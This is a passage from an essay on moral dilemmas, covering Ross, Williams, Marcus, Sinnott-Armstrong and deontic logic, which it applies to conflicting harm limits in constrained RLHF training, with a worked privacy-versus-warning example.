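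Ross had already answered that his rivals are no better off. Someone who thinks we should produce the most good still has to decide whether some amount of knowledge is better than some amount of pleasure, and has only an opinion to go on. He also saw no reason to expect morality to be tidy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a reply to Rawls, who avoided the weighing problem by ranking his principles of justice. Such a ranking forbids violating rights even trivially to bring an enormous benefit to the worst off, and many people find this harder to accept than the lack of a formula.

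These replies work well against rival theories, but they are little use to a developer, who needs numbers. Early RLHF is probably the closest thing in training to Ross's method, because the reward model learned from annotators' overall verdicts without anyone stating a rule. But nobody can then tell how much privacy harm the model will allow, which is a reason to have separate limits.

Good weights also can't correct a harm score that leaves out relevant facts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* labels a response unsafe if it could help anyone do harm, whatever purpose the user states. Giving the same address to a rescuer and to a stalker would therefore get the same score, and no weight applied afterwards could distinguish the two cases. Ross held that whether an act is right depends on its whole nature.

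A developer who is unsure of the weights can at least check how much the result depends on them. In the running example, $p$ is 0.7 if the privacy cap exceeds the failure-to-warn cap by less than about 1.2, and 0.3 if the difference is more than about 2.8. If every plausible pair of caps falls within the same one of these two ranges, their exact values don't affect $p$.

### Duties of equal or incomparable weight

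Weighing seems to require that one duty be heavier than the other, and neither of Sophie's is. Ross doesn't discuss a case like hers, but his definition of a right act covers it. An act is right if, of all the available acts, it has the greatest balance of features that count for it over those that count against it. If saving one child and saving the other tie for the greatest balance, saving either is right. This is close to Brink's disjunctive obligation.

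Incomparable duties are harder for this view to handle. Suppose the guard adds that one of the children, if saved, will get an extra piece of bread. If Sophie's reasons were exactly equal before, this should tip the balance, but hardly anyone would say that she must now save that child. Her reasons therefore seem to be neither equal nor unequal. A Rossian could reply that moral judgement is too rough to detect such small differences, and that failing to see an answer doesn't show there is none, as with Sartre's student. This reply is less convincing in Sophie's case, because she has nothing more to find out about the children or the guard's offer. The Rossian could instead admit that weighing sometimes gives no answer, which leaves room for genuine dilemmas.

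Training can't represent two duties as incomparable, because it compares them as numbers, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. When the caps are equal, the reward breaks the tie, and a reward advantage of 2 points moves $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7. But the reward measures how helpful annotators found a response, which is an odd basis for choosing between someone's privacy and their safety. Baum and colleagues propose choosing at random, which at least treats the two claims alike.

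### Constraints with a price

A side constraint is a rule that restricts how you may pursue your aims, not another aim. Harm limits look like side constraints, but they seem to become heavily weighted aims once violations carry a penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes harmlessness as "non-negotiable" because violations always incur a penalty. Yet if the penalty is fixed, a model can still gain by violating a limit when the reward is large enough. Suppose the privacy limit of 0.3 were the only limit in the address example. Enforcing it takes a weight of about 2.8. With a fixed penalty of 2, the model would disclose half of the addresses, because the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty. In practice, the paper uses a moderate fixed weight, which was enough to keep safety high in its tests.

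A Rossian would say that a duty can yield to weightier duties without yielding to anything else. A promise gives way when there is a serious accident, but not for convenience or for one extra unit of good in a thousand. In training, this would mean that one limit may override another, but the reward may not override either.

Caps don't guarantee this. With caps of 11 for privacy and 10 for failure to warn, privacy has 10% more weight, but the reward for disclosure outweighs that difference and $p$ is 0.7. Caps of 110 and 100 have the same ratio but give $p = 0.3$. High caps therefore keep the reward from determining the outcome, but they bring back the problem of large multipliers. At a weight of 110, an error of 0.01 in a privacy score makes one wording three times as likely relative to another.

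Training in two stages avoids both problems. A developer would first find the policies with the smallest weighted total of violations, then maximise the reward among them. This ranks the limits above the reward and weighs them against each other, so it is probably the closest that training with limits can come to Ross. The result is also very sensitive to the weights. If privacy weighs 1% more than failure to warn, $p$ is 0.3, and if it weighs 1% less, $p$ is 0.7. Ross's account is sensitive in the same way, because however small the difference in weight between two duties, you ought to do the heavier one, and the other calls only for compunction and repair.

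## The view that genuine dilemmas exist

Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still feel compunction and make amends. Defenders of genuine dilemmas ask why this is so if keeping the promise was never the person's actual duty. They answer that a duty can still bind someone who had good reason to act against it. Some conclude that a person can do wrong whatever she does.

### Regret after acting for the best

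In his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", included in the 1973 collection *Problems of the Self*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams starts by comparing beliefs with desires. A man might believe that a certain politician became a minister in October 1964 and that this politician is a Conservative. When he learns that no Conservative became a minister that month, at least one of the beliefs weakens, and once he decides which is false he no longer holds it. Desires, however, can conflict without weakening. A thirsty man in a comfortable chair doesn't want a drink any less because he would have to get up for it. If he gives up the drink, he may still want it, and a desire that he can never satisfy again may turn into regret.

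Williams thinks moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire. Someone torn between two obligations is trying to act for the best, not to find and discard a false obligation. Afterwards he can be sure that he acted for the best and still regret what he left undone, or try to "make it up" to the people he let down. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon kills his daughter for the sake of the Greek expedition against Troy. He may accept that his responsibilities as a commander made this the better choice. Even so, Williams says, only a glib moralist would call him irrational for lying awake at night. He lies awake because he is certain of what he has done, and he need not doubt his choice.

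A critic could say that this distress isn't a moral reaction, since Agamemnon could be appalled by what he did without thinking he ought not to have done it. Williams replies that distress and moral belief are hard to separate. If a man believes he ought not to cause needless suffering, his distress at causing it partly expresses that belief. Some regrets can only come from a moral thought, such as a man's regret at breaking a promise for a good reason when nobody was hurt.

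Williams uses these reactions against theories on which only one of two conflicting duties applied. If such a theory were right, a person who chose correctly would naturally feel relief at having avoided a mistake. His contemporary R. M. Hare held that a person in a conflict has to revise at least one of the principles that produced it. Williams objects that the only thing left to regret would then be having started with principles that were too simple. Hare's view also implies that the same situation could never trouble the person again. But people sometimes learn instead to avoid such situations, because both duties apply in them.

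People also can't escape moral conflict by caring less. A man can give up a desire that keeps frustrating him without denying that he had it, but he can't consistently become indifferent to a moral claim and still admit that it was one. Williams concludes that moral conflicts are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder". To allow for such conflicts, he suggests dropping agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.

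The regret that Williams describes can arise even when one duty clearly mattered more, so it doesn't establish a genuine dilemma, only the weaker claim that a losing duty keeps some of its force. Fives (2024) argues that even this claim needs an explanation of why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. Williams had made much the same complaint about Ross, finding it obscure how a mere claim to be someone's duty could leave further obligations behind once it had failed.

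### Guilt and prevention

The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus went further in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus*, she thought guilt is the appropriate response to an unmet duty even when the agent could not have met all her duties. Suppose you promised to return some weapons but refuse because the owner now intends to hurt innocent people. You have still broken a promise you could have kept. Being unable to keep it and also prevent the harm doesn't cancel it.

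Marcus did not believe that adding qualifications and priorities to moral rules would always give a clear reason to choose one option over the other. In one of her cases, two patients need a doctor equally and he can save only one. She blamed the situation rather than the doctor or his moral code, writing that "the circumstances of the world conspire against us." She called such a code consistent because people could obey all of it in other circumstances.

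Marcus thought guilt was useful because it motivates people to obey a second-order duty "to arrange our lives and institutions so as to minimize or avoid dilemmas". A hospital, for instance, could keep a second doctor on call. No one can fulfil this duty completely, but Marcus thought it still holds as an ideal to work towards. Sixteen years later she had softened the duty, describing it as burdensome and beyond what morality strictly requires, because a life arranged to avoid conflicts may also be a poorer one. For example, a person could avoid conflicts between promises by never making any. She added that we want people in public life who feel this kind of guilt and try to avoid such conflicts, yet accept the moral risk of holding office.

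Greenspan (1983) agrees with Marcus that the doctor's problem is more than uncertainty about which patient to save, but finds it implausible that the doctor would be guilty whichever patient he saved. The fact that guilt motivates prevention also doesn't show that anyone deserves to feel it. A hospital manager who mistakenly believed that he had wronged a patient might be just as keen to hire the second doctor.

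### The argument from remainder

Whatever a duty leaves behind when someone doesn't fulfil it is its moral remainder. Later writers turned the observations of Williams and Marcus into an argument, which in its simplest form has two premises:

1. Guilt is fitting only if the person has done wrong.
2. In some conflicts, guilt is fitting whichever option the person takes.
3. Therefore, in some conflicts, the person does wrong whichever option she takes.

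Sartre's student is the usual illustration. He will probably feel guilty about leaving his mother if he joins the Free French, and about not fighting if he stays. The second premise requires more than a prediction about his feelings, since people can feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. His guilt has to be fitting, and equally so whichever he chooses.

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, disputes the second premise. He points out that regret is appropriate whenever some good is lost or something bad happens, even if nobody could have prevented it. The student can regret his mother's loneliness, or regret living in a world where such choices arise, while believing that he did what he ought to have done. Remorse, however, involves believing that one has acted wrongly. If we assume that the student ought to feel remorse whatever he does, we have already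 assumed that he does wrong whatever he does, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Earl Conee made a similar objection in 1982.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between regret and guilt with an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she saved his life and has no reason to think she did wrong. Regret can therefore be as strong as guilt, so we can't tell them apart by the strength of the feeling.

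Nair (2015), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, notes that McConnell's objection assumes that only a judgement of wrongdoing distinguishes guilt from other bad feelings about one's own past acts. Defenders can answer that if something else distinguishes them, we could recognise guilt first and infer the wrongdoing from it. One possible difference is who has the feeling and towards whom. Any decent stranger would regret the death of Sophie's child, but Sophie's feeling is about what she did to that child, and she might want forgiveness, which a stranger would have no reason to seek.

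This answer faces a difficulty with the first premise, because people can have such feelings without having done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, who is driving carefully when a boy on a sled shoots out in front of his car and dies. Bill is not at fault, but he feels something very like guilt, and we would find it strange if he calmly said he owed the parents no apology. Williams later named this kind of feeling "agent-regret". Like guilt, it is about one's own act, but it doesn't depend on fault. Someone who denies that genuine dilemmas exist can say that Sophie feels an extreme form of agent-regret.

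In *Moral Dilemmas Revisited*, Foot (2002) likewise argues, against Marcus and Williams, that feeling guilty in a serious conflict doesn't imply that one *is* guilty. Making amends doesn't imply guilt either. A coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda may still encourage Belinda and give her tips, out of ordinary decency. Sayre-McCord accepts that a person may owe an explanation, an apology or compensation after a conflict, but he counts this as evidence of a dilemma only if there are also grounds for blame or guilt.

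So the argument from remainder doesn't prove that dilemmas exist, but its failure doesn't show that the opponents are right either. Someone who insists that Sophie should feel only regret is also assuming an answer to whether she did wrong. Both sides can explain why she feels terrible, so to decide between them we need a reason that doesn't depend on how she feels.

### The argument from symmetry

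Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Moral Dilemmas* (1988) offers such a reason, based on conflicts in which the two requirements are equally strong. Applied to Sophie, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Sophie is morally required to save each of her children.
2. A conflict removes a requirement only if a stronger requirement overrides it.
3. The two requirements are equally strong, so neither overrides the other.
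4. Therefore both remain in force, although she cannot meet both.

Opponents deny the second step. They say a tie leaves only a single obligation, to save one child or the other. They compare Sophie to a donor whose reasons for choosing among good charities are just as evenly matched.

The donor's case is a problem for the argument from symmetry, because he would face a dilemma if equal reasons were enough to create one. Defenders need to say how Sophie's case differs. The most likely difference is that each of Sophie's children has a claim on her, while no charity has a claim on the donor's money. Sayre-McCord, who rejects dilemmas, also considers such claims important, and doesn't count a choice among equally needy people as a dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on the agent.

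The argument is therefore strongest when someone owes each duty to a particular person. Suppose a woman has made equally important promises to two friends and, through no fault of her own, can keep only one. If her only duty once the promises conflict is to keep one or the other, she owes nothing in particular to the friend she lets down. That sounds wrong, since this friend seems entitled to complain and the other does not. Opponents can reply, with Ross, that she owes the friend amends but has done nothing wrong. They must then accept that the promise still counts for something after the conflict, which is much of what Williams wanted to show.

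How much the argument proves depends on what "requirement" means. Sinnott-Armstrong counts a moral reason as a requirement if it would be wrong to go against it without a justification, and defines a dilemma as a conflict between requirements that are not overridden. On these definitions Sophie clearly faces a dilemma, but it doesn't follow that she does wrong whatever she does, because having to save the other child might count as her justification. An opponent who accepts the disjunctive duty could agree with nearly all of this. Marcus's claim that the agent is guilty either way is much stronger, and symmetry alone doesn't support it.

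Exact equality must also be rare. But duties may be incomparable, and Nair suggests this might be true of the student's duties to his mother and to the resistance. Sinnott-Armstrong defends a limited version of the idea. Saving a life clearly outranks keeping a trivial promise, but there may be no fact about which of two more closely matched requirements is stronger. If so, dilemmas don't require an exact tie and could be fairly common. However, the disjunctive reply can be made here too, and Nair applies it to the student, who ought to either fight or stay at home.

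Lisa Tessman, another defender of dilemmas, bases her argument on the kind of loss involved instead of on how the duties compare. In her view, a requirement is negotiable if other goods can make up for breaking it, and non-negotiable if breaking it imposes a cost that nobody should have to bear. When two non-negotiable requirements conflict, failure is inevitable even if one option is better than the other. This fits Sophie's case better than the argument from equally strong duties does, because her choice would be just as terrible if her reasons were slightly unequal. An opponent can still reply that such a cost shows that the guard did wrong but shows nothing about Sophie.

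### Asking for advice

McConnell also argues against dilemmas from the fact that people in apparent dilemmas ask for advice. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Isabella, who is devoted to her religious vows, can save her brother from execution only by sleeping with the man who condemned him. If she asks a believer in genuine dilemmas what she ought to do, McConnell says, the believer can only tell her that she ought to do each of two incompatible things, which she already knew. Her question makes sense only if she thinks there is one thing she ought to do. If she had faced a genuine dilemma, she would also have no need to wonder afterwards whether she had done wrong.

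McConnell considers a reply from someone who believes in genuine dilemmas: she can't tell whether her own dilemma is genuine, so it still makes sense to ask what to do. He thinks this reply weakens her position too much. If nobody can ever tell, she has no grounds for calling any particular dilemma genuine. If people can sometimes tell, then it must sometimes be irrational to keep asking and doubting, and he sees no plausible way to say when.

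Williams's essay contains a better reply. He distinguishes the "ought" in "I ought to keep my promise" from the one in "What ought I to do?", which asks for a decision. A man with two conflicting moral duties might ask two friends what he ought to do. One recommends fulfilling one of the duties, for moral reasons, and the other tells him to take a break from morality and go to the pictures. Both have answered his question, so it can't have meant "Which of these moral duties is real?" A believer in dilemmas can therefore advise Isabella to take one option without denying that she has a duty to take the other.

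McConnell's demand for a way to recognise genuine dilemmas is harder to meet, though part of it is easier to meet in training than in ordinary life. A certificate of infeasibility proves to a developer that no policy can meet all the limits. The developer still has to judge whether the limits express real duties and whether one overrides another.

### What training leaves behind

In the address example, a model trained under two limits of 0.3 discloses half of the addresses and exceeds both limits by 0.2. A defender of dilemmas would expect this to leave a moral remainder, and of the numbers that training leaves behind, the multiplier looks at first like the best candidate. It rises after each breach and makes similar breaches less likely, which is roughly the use that Marcus saw in guilt. If the multiplier starts at zero and the rule against negative values never applies, it also works as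 a kind of memory, because it equals the step size times the sum of all the violations so far.

A multiplier can be positive even when the policy meets every limit. With both limits at 0.6, training settled at $p = 0.6$, where the policy meets both, and the privacy multiplier was still about 1.6. This means that tightening the privacy limit from 0.60 to 0.59 would lower the best achievable training objective, which is the reward minus the KL penalty, by about 0.016. The failure-to-warn multiplier was zero in the same run, although four in ten of the people in danger might never get a warning. If multipliers measured guilt, the policy would be guilty over privacy despite meeting both limits, but not over the missed warnings.

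When the limits cannot all be met, the multiplier mostly measures how long training has gone on, since it keeps rising after the model's behaviour and both violations have stopped changing. It can't measure how much the score would fall if a limit were tightened, because no policy meets all the limits in the first place. It also doesn't do what Marcus wanted guilt to do, which was to make people change the circumstances that produced the conflict.

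Its memory is also of the wrong kind. If a policy exceeds a limit by 0.3 for ten updates and then stays 0.1 below it for thirty, the multiplier returns to where it started. Keeping later promises doesn't settle what you owe for an earlier one. Besides, the breaches that a multiplier adds up normally occur on training prompts, where no real person is waiting for a warning. The developer then releases the policy and discards the multipliers before the model answers its first real request. (Some methods apply a multiplier while the model is in use, but even there it only influences the next response.)

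The leftover violation comes closer, because it measures a failure to do what the limit required. But it is an average and doesn't identify anyone. If the model discloses an address in 50 out of 100 requests and the limit allows 30, the violation is 20 disclosures per 100, but no particular 20 of the 50 are the excess. If disclosure without consent wrongs a person, it presumably wrongs all 50 people, and a model that met the limit exactly would still have wronged 30. A violation can also appear when nobody was harmed, as when Han's miscalibrated scorer estimated the refusal rate at well above its true value.

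A certificate of infeasibility can identify the limits that cannot all be met together, because a limit unrelated to the conflict can have a weight of zero. But the certificate is true before the model has answered anyone, so it can't be what remains after a duty is broken. It corresponds to the premise in the philosophical argument that the agent cannot do both required actions.

None of the three numbers is therefore a moral remainder, and the formal similarity between a rising multiplier and a guilty conscience is misleading. If breaching a limit leaves something owed, the obligation must lie in the relation between the people affected and whoever decided to train and release the model.

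### What developers would owe

Williams and Marcus did not write about training, so any advice to developers is an inference from their arguments, and it assumes that the limits express real duties to the people they protect. On that assumption, a defender of dilemmas would first ask a developer to keep a record of the breach. It would be easier to raise both limits to 0.5 and report that the model meets them. This resembles Hare's way of resolving a conflict, in which the person revises the principles and has nothing to regret. Higher limits may be right for the next model, but the record should still contain the original limits of 0.3, the violations of 0.2, and who accepted them. Dropping the failure-to-warn limit altogether would be worse, because it would only hide the conflict if the developer still believes that people in danger have a claim to be warned.

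The developer should also disclose the breach in terms that the people affected can use. It should say that the model gives out an address in about half of such requests and that in the other half a warning may not arrive, because a violation of 0.2 means little to most of them.

To repair a harm, the developer needs information about individual cases, which averages don't contain. It can't tell someone that a stranger now has her address unless it knows which response disclosed it, and keeping logs of such responses creates another privacy risk. Missed warnings are even harder to repair, since the developer may never learn who was in danger or what happened to them. If Tessman is right about non-negotiable requirements, some of these losses can't be compensated, though the developer would still owe an apology or a payment.

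Someone who denies that genuine dilemmas exist could accept most of this. Ross holds that we owe amends even when breaching a duty was justified, and anyone who regrets a bad outcome has a reason to prevent the next one. The two sides disagree about whether the developer must also admit to having done wrong. The answer matters for blame, and perhaps for whether the developer should apologize by saying "we wronged you" or "we are sorry this happened".

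Marcus's duty to prevent conflicts would probably change a developer's work the most. Further training under the same two limits can't fulfil it, so the developer has to change what the model can do. For example, the developer could let the model pass on the warning itself, which would have met both limits. Building a reliable way to do this takes time and money, and Marcus came to think that avoiding conflicts can demand too much of a person. But a company that expects thousands of these requests has a weaker excuse than someone who faces such a choice once.

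## Does the logic of obligation rule dilemmas out?

Arguments about guilt did not settle whether genuine dilemmas exist, but some opponents think logic can rule them out, because anyone who believes in them will end up contradicting herself. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at a distant gym at the same time. Suppose the promises matter equally and the clash isn't her fault. "Mary ought to be at the airport" contradicts "It is not the case that Mary ought to be at the airport", but not "Mary ought to be at the gym", even though she can't be at both. To derive a contradiction, opponents need further principles about obligation, which they supply in two standard ways.

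Below, $A$ means that Mary is at the airport at seven, and $B$ means that she is at the gym at seven. $O$ means that she ought, all things considered, to do what follows it. $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that" and $\Box$ means "necessarily", in the physical and not just the logical sense.

### The argument from agglomeration

| Line | In symbols | In words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $OA$ | Mary ought to be at the airport. | Dilemma |
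| 2 | $OB$ | Mary ought to be at the gym. | Dilemma |
| 3 | $\neg\Diamond(A \land B)$ | She cannot be at both. | Dilemma |
| 4 | $(OA \land OB) \rightarrow O(A \land B)$ | If she ought to do each, she ought to do both. | Agglomeration |
| 5 | $O(A \land B) \rightarrow \Diamond(A \land B)$ | If she ought to do both, she can do both. | Ought implies can |
| 6 | $O(A \land B)$ | She ought to do both. | 1, 2, 4 |
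| 7 | $\neg O(A \land B)$ | It is not the case that she ought to do both. | 3, 5 |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first five lines is false. McConnell keeps both principles and denies that moral dilemmas exist. In his view, if Mary really ought to do each of two things, then she can do both.

Both principles have some support. Nair supports "ought implies can" with an example about advice. If you told Joan that she ought to draw a square circle, she could fairly complain that this was bad advice. The principle explains why, because it implies that what you told her could not be true.

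The best evidence for agglomeration is an inference that nearly everyone makes. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and his religion forbids him to fight, so he ought to perform alternative service. The first step in this inference is agglomeration, which combines the two duties into a single duty to fight or perform alternative service, and not to fight. He can fulfill that duty only by performing alternative service, so he has a duty to perform it. This second step uses the principle, often called inheritance, that whatever a duty necessitates is itself a duty.

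### Giving up agglomeration

Williams rejected line 4. He thought that anyone who understands a conflict believes she ought to do *each* thing, not that she ought to do both. She can do each. Fives notes that Williams returned to the point in 1985, arguing that "ought implies can" does not exclude conflicts by itself and that philosophers who want to exclude them have to add agglomeration as a requirement.

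Williams also thought that the impossibility of meeting both duties in a moral conflict comes from the world, not from logic. He redescribes Agamemnon's seemingly direct opposition, that he ought to kill his daughter and ought not to, as two duties, to further the expedition and not to kill. These clash only because a goddess is holding up the fleet.

Both sides should accept that agglomeration sometimes fails. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends "ought implies can" even for pro tanto duties. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons to potential actions, and potential actions to what the agent has the ability and opportunity to do. If he is right and pro tanto duties also agglomerate, then by the argument in the table above, pro tanto duties can never conflict. But they obviously do, as when someone on the way to lunch with a friend comes across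 an accident. So a follower of Ross who accepts Vranas's principle must deny agglomeration for pro tanto duties, and can insist on it only for what someone ought to do all things considered.

If we drop agglomeration altogether, we can no longer conclude that Smith ought to perform alternative service. Beirlaen adds that if Mary's appointment at the airport were at ten instead of seven, she would naturally conclude that she ought to keep both appointments. He therefore proposes restricting the principle so that two duties combine only if the person can fulfil both. Van der Torre and Tan report that Bas van Fraassen had already considered a rule of this kind, which he called "consistent aggregation", in "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973).

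This looks like exactly the right amount of agglomeration, but it fails badly. Lou Goble explains why in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues (2013). Suppose the logic keeps inheritance. Mary ought to be at the gym, which necessitates being away from the airport, so she ought to be away from the airport. She also ought to be there. Now let $C$ be anything possible, such as robbing a bank. Being at the airport necessitates being at the airport *or* robbing a bank, and being away from it necessitates being away *or* robbing a bank. By inheritance, she ought to do each of these odd things. She can do both, by robbing a bank, so the restricted rule combines them. But

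$$(A \lor C) \land (\neg A \lor C) \;\leftrightarrow\; C$$

and so she ought to rob a bank. One clash of promises has made every possible act obligatory. Logicians call this deontic explosion, and Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call a logic conflict-tolerant if it avoids it.

Ross wrote that if an act were both required and forbidden, it would "put an end to all ethical judgment". He didn't explain how, and McConnell found the remark puzzling. Explosion also makes sense of this remark, because Ross would be right if a single conflict made everything obligatory.

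### Van Fraassen's commands

Van Fraassen's own logic derives duties from commands. In the simplest version, as Goble presents it, you ought to do something if you are under a command that you can obey, but only by doing that thing. Commands are neither true nor false, so two of them can clash without contradiction. If we treat Mary's promises as commands, she ought to be at the airport because of one and at the gym because of the other. No single command requires both, so agglomeration fails, but "ought implies can" still holds.

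This version has the same trouble with Smith, as van Fraassen saw. He wondered whether the logic needed to refer directly to the commands as well as to the duties. That idea works in a more developed version, where you ought to do whatever follows from some set of your commands that you could obey together. Smith can obey "fight or serve" and "don't fight" together, and they jointly require him to serve. Mary has no duty to rob the bank, because no set of commands that she can obey together requires it. The developed version avoids the explosion, which came from combining duties already weakened with an "or", because it combines only the original commands.

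Van der Torre and Tan block the explosion in a similar way, by requiring that duties be combined before their consequences are drawn out. Goble objects that this describes a procedure, and that if a conclusion follows from some premises, the order of derivation shouldn't matter. I think the appeal to commands is the better explanation, because it gives a reason why the weakened duties shouldn't combine.

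The command-based logic also has a drawback, because what a person ought to do can depend on how the commands are divided. Goble describes a man, Roberts, who ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, and who also ought not to pay but to volunteer. Roberts can register and volunteer. But if each duty comes from a single command, it doesn't follow that he ought to do both. The two commands conflict over the taxes, so no set of commands he can obey requires both registering and volunteering. If the commands were split into four, the conclusion would follow. Goble leaves open whether a good logic should deliver that conclusion.

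### Giving up "ought implies can"

In "Moral Dilemmas" (1962), E. J. Lemmon instead treated dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can". On his view, Mary ought to be at both places even though she can't be.

Nair points out that rejecting this principle alone doesn't help much. By agglomeration, Mary has a duty to do something impossible. An impossibility necessitates everything, so by inheritance she again ought to rob a bank, and she also ought to draw a square circle. Lemmon kept both agglomeration and inheritance, so his position leads to explosion.

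One could instead deny that an impossibility necessitates everything. Paraconsistent logics do this, but they must also give up the step from "P or Q" and "not P" to "Q". Smith's reasoning depends on that step, so anyone who takes this approach has to explain in some other way why the reasoning looks valid.

Some objections to "ought implies can" have nothing to do with dilemmas. In one from Sinnott-Armstrong, which Beirlaen discusses, Adams ought to meet Brown at five and has to leave work by half past four to get there, but he decides to stay at his desk. If "ought" implies "can", his duty to meet Brown lapses at half past four, and he seems to have escaped it by making himself unable to fulfil it. Beirlaen replies that Adams isn't behaving in the rational way that morality presupposes, which doesn't really answer the worry. A simpler reply is that Adams had a duty to leave on time, broke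 it, and now owes Brown an apology. Even if the objection succeeds, it concerns someone who deliberately made himself unable to keep an appointment, so it gives no reason to think that Mary, who did nothing of the kind, has a duty to be in two places at once.

### The argument from inheritance

The other derivation uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can".

| Line | In symbols | In words | Source |
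|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $OA$ | Mary ought to be at the airport. | Dilemma |
| 2 | $OB$ | Mary ought to be at the gym. | Dilemma |
| 3 | $\neg\Diamond(A \land B)$ | She cannot be at both. | Dilemma |
| 4 | $\Box(B \rightarrow \neg A)$ | Necessarily, if she is at the gym, she is not at the airport. | 3 |
| 5 | $\Box(B \rightarrow \neg A) \rightarrow (OB \rightarrow O\neg A)$ | If being at the gym necessitates not being at the airport, a duty to do the first is a duty to do the second. | Inheritance |
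| 6 | $O\neg A$ | She ought not to be at the airport. | 2, 4, 5 |
| 7 | $OA \rightarrow \neg O\neg A$ | If she ought to be at the airport, it is not the case that she ought not to be. | Deontic consistency |
| 8 | $\neg O\neg A$ | It is not the case that she ought not to be at the airport. | 1, 7 |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Most of the debate has been about agglomeration and "ought implies can", perhaps because of Williams's influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this odd, since inheritance and deontic consistency are more plausibly true by definition. Deontic consistency follows from two simpler principles, that whatever is obligatory is permissible and that whatever is permissible is not forbidden, so anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one of those.

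Lemmon and van Fraassen both accept inheritance, so they have to give up deontic consistency and let the same act be both obligatory and forbidden. This is a serious drawback, and Lemmon himself remarked that without deontic consistency only truisms and paradoxes remain. Williams's redescription of Agamemnon's case doesn't avoid the problem, because if furthering the expedition necessitates the killing, inheritance implies that Agamemnon has a duty to kill as well as a duty not to.

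Defenders of dilemmas more often reject inheritance, and they have independent evidence against it. Around 1200 Stephen Langton observed that a man can visit his sick father only if the father is sick, but someone who wills the visit need not will the sickness. Hilpinen and McNamara, who recount this in the same handbook as Goble's chapter, note that the point applies equally to "ought". The son ought to visit his sick father, but it isn't true that the father ought to be sick.

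Langton's example doesn't fully apply to Mary's case, because going to the gym makes Mary miss the airport, whereas the visit doesn't make the father sick. An opponent of dilemmas could restrict inheritance to what an action brings about and still derive line 6. The defender then has to say that missing the airport is a side effect of a duty, not a duty itself. This is fairly plausible, since Mary promised nobody that she would stay away from the airport.

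But giving up inheritance entirely would again rule out too many good inferences. If Jones ought to tell a joke and sing a song, Jones ought to tell a joke. Goble once proposed that inheritance should apply only to unconflicted duties, meaning those where there is no duty to do the opposite. This blocks the explosion and preserves the inference about Jones. It also preserves the inference about Smith, if we add that his duty not to fight is unconflicted. Goble has since become less optimistic about the proposal, and admits that there is little reason to adopt the restriction except that it works.

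The argument from inheritance also covers only conflicts between two duties. Suppose Sophie faces three prohibitions: she must not condemn the first child, must not condemn the second, and must not refuse to choose. She can keep any two of these together, so keeping one does not by itself require breaking another. To derive a contradiction, an opponent of dilemmas must first combine two of the prohibitions into a single duty, so the argument again depends on agglomeration.

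Neither derivation alone can settle whether there are moral dilemmas. Each shows that certain claims can't all be true, and one of them is that dilemmas exist. If a defender of dilemmas rejects a principle only because it rules them out, and an opponent rejects dilemmas because of the principle, they are at a standoff. The defender's position is stronger than this suggests, because full agglomeration and unrestricted inheritance both face other objections. But she still lacks a replacement that doesn't look ad hoc.

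### Harm limits as sets of policies

The argument from agglomeration has a close counterpart in training. Each harm limit picks out the set of policies that meet it:

$$\Pi_i = \{\pi : J_i(\pi) \le d_i\}$$

In the address example, $\Pi_1$ is the set of policies that meet the privacy limit, and $\Pi_2$ is the set that meet the failure-to-warn limit. Neither set is empty, just as Mary can keep either promise. But no policy is in both sets, which corresponds to line 3. A certificate of infeasibility proves this.

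Demanding a policy in $\Pi_1 \cap \Pi_2$, the overlap of the two sets, agglomerates two demands into one. The training problem does this because its goal is the best policy that meets *every* limit. "Ought implies can" would then be the rule that nobody may demand a policy from an empty set.

Even explosion has a counterpart in harm limits. Suppose the limits require a feature if every policy that meets them all has it. When no policy meets them all, every feature is trivially required, including incompatible ones, such as disclosing every address and disclosing none, and ones unrelated to the limits, such as answering in rhyme.

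Nothing like this happens in a training run, because the multiplier update never uses the overlap between the sets of policies that meet each limit. Each multiplier responds only to its own limit, and the policy responds to the sum of the penalties. With finitely many possible responses, some policy always does best against that sum, even when the sets don't overlap. The problem agglomerates the limits by requiring one policy to meet them all, but the procedure never imposes that joint requirement. When no policy can meet them all, the multipliers never settle.

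Inheritance, the principle that whatever follows from a requirement is also required, has a counterpart in training too. Every policy in $\Pi_1$ lies outside $\Pi_2$, so under this principle the privacy limit would require the model to *exceed* the failure-to-warn limit. No multiplier enforces that requirement. Training penalizes a policy that gives too many warnings only for the addresses it discloses.

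Three limits can reproduce the gap in the argument from inheritance. Suppose the model can disclose the address, withhold it, or ask for proof of the danger, and each response does 1 unit of a different kind of harm and none of the other two. If the average harm of each kind is limited to 0.3, the model can meet any two limits by more often choosing the response that the third limit covers, so a developer who checked the limits in pairs would find no conflict. But the model can't meet all three, because the average harms sum to 1 and the limits sum to 0.9.

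### Marcus on consistent rules

Marcus's claim that a code with dilemmas can be consistent depends on how she defines consistency. She counts rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there. In an example from Williams, a man thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting. The man's principles fail Marcus's test, but Mary's promises pass it because she could keep them in a world where the gym is next to the airport.

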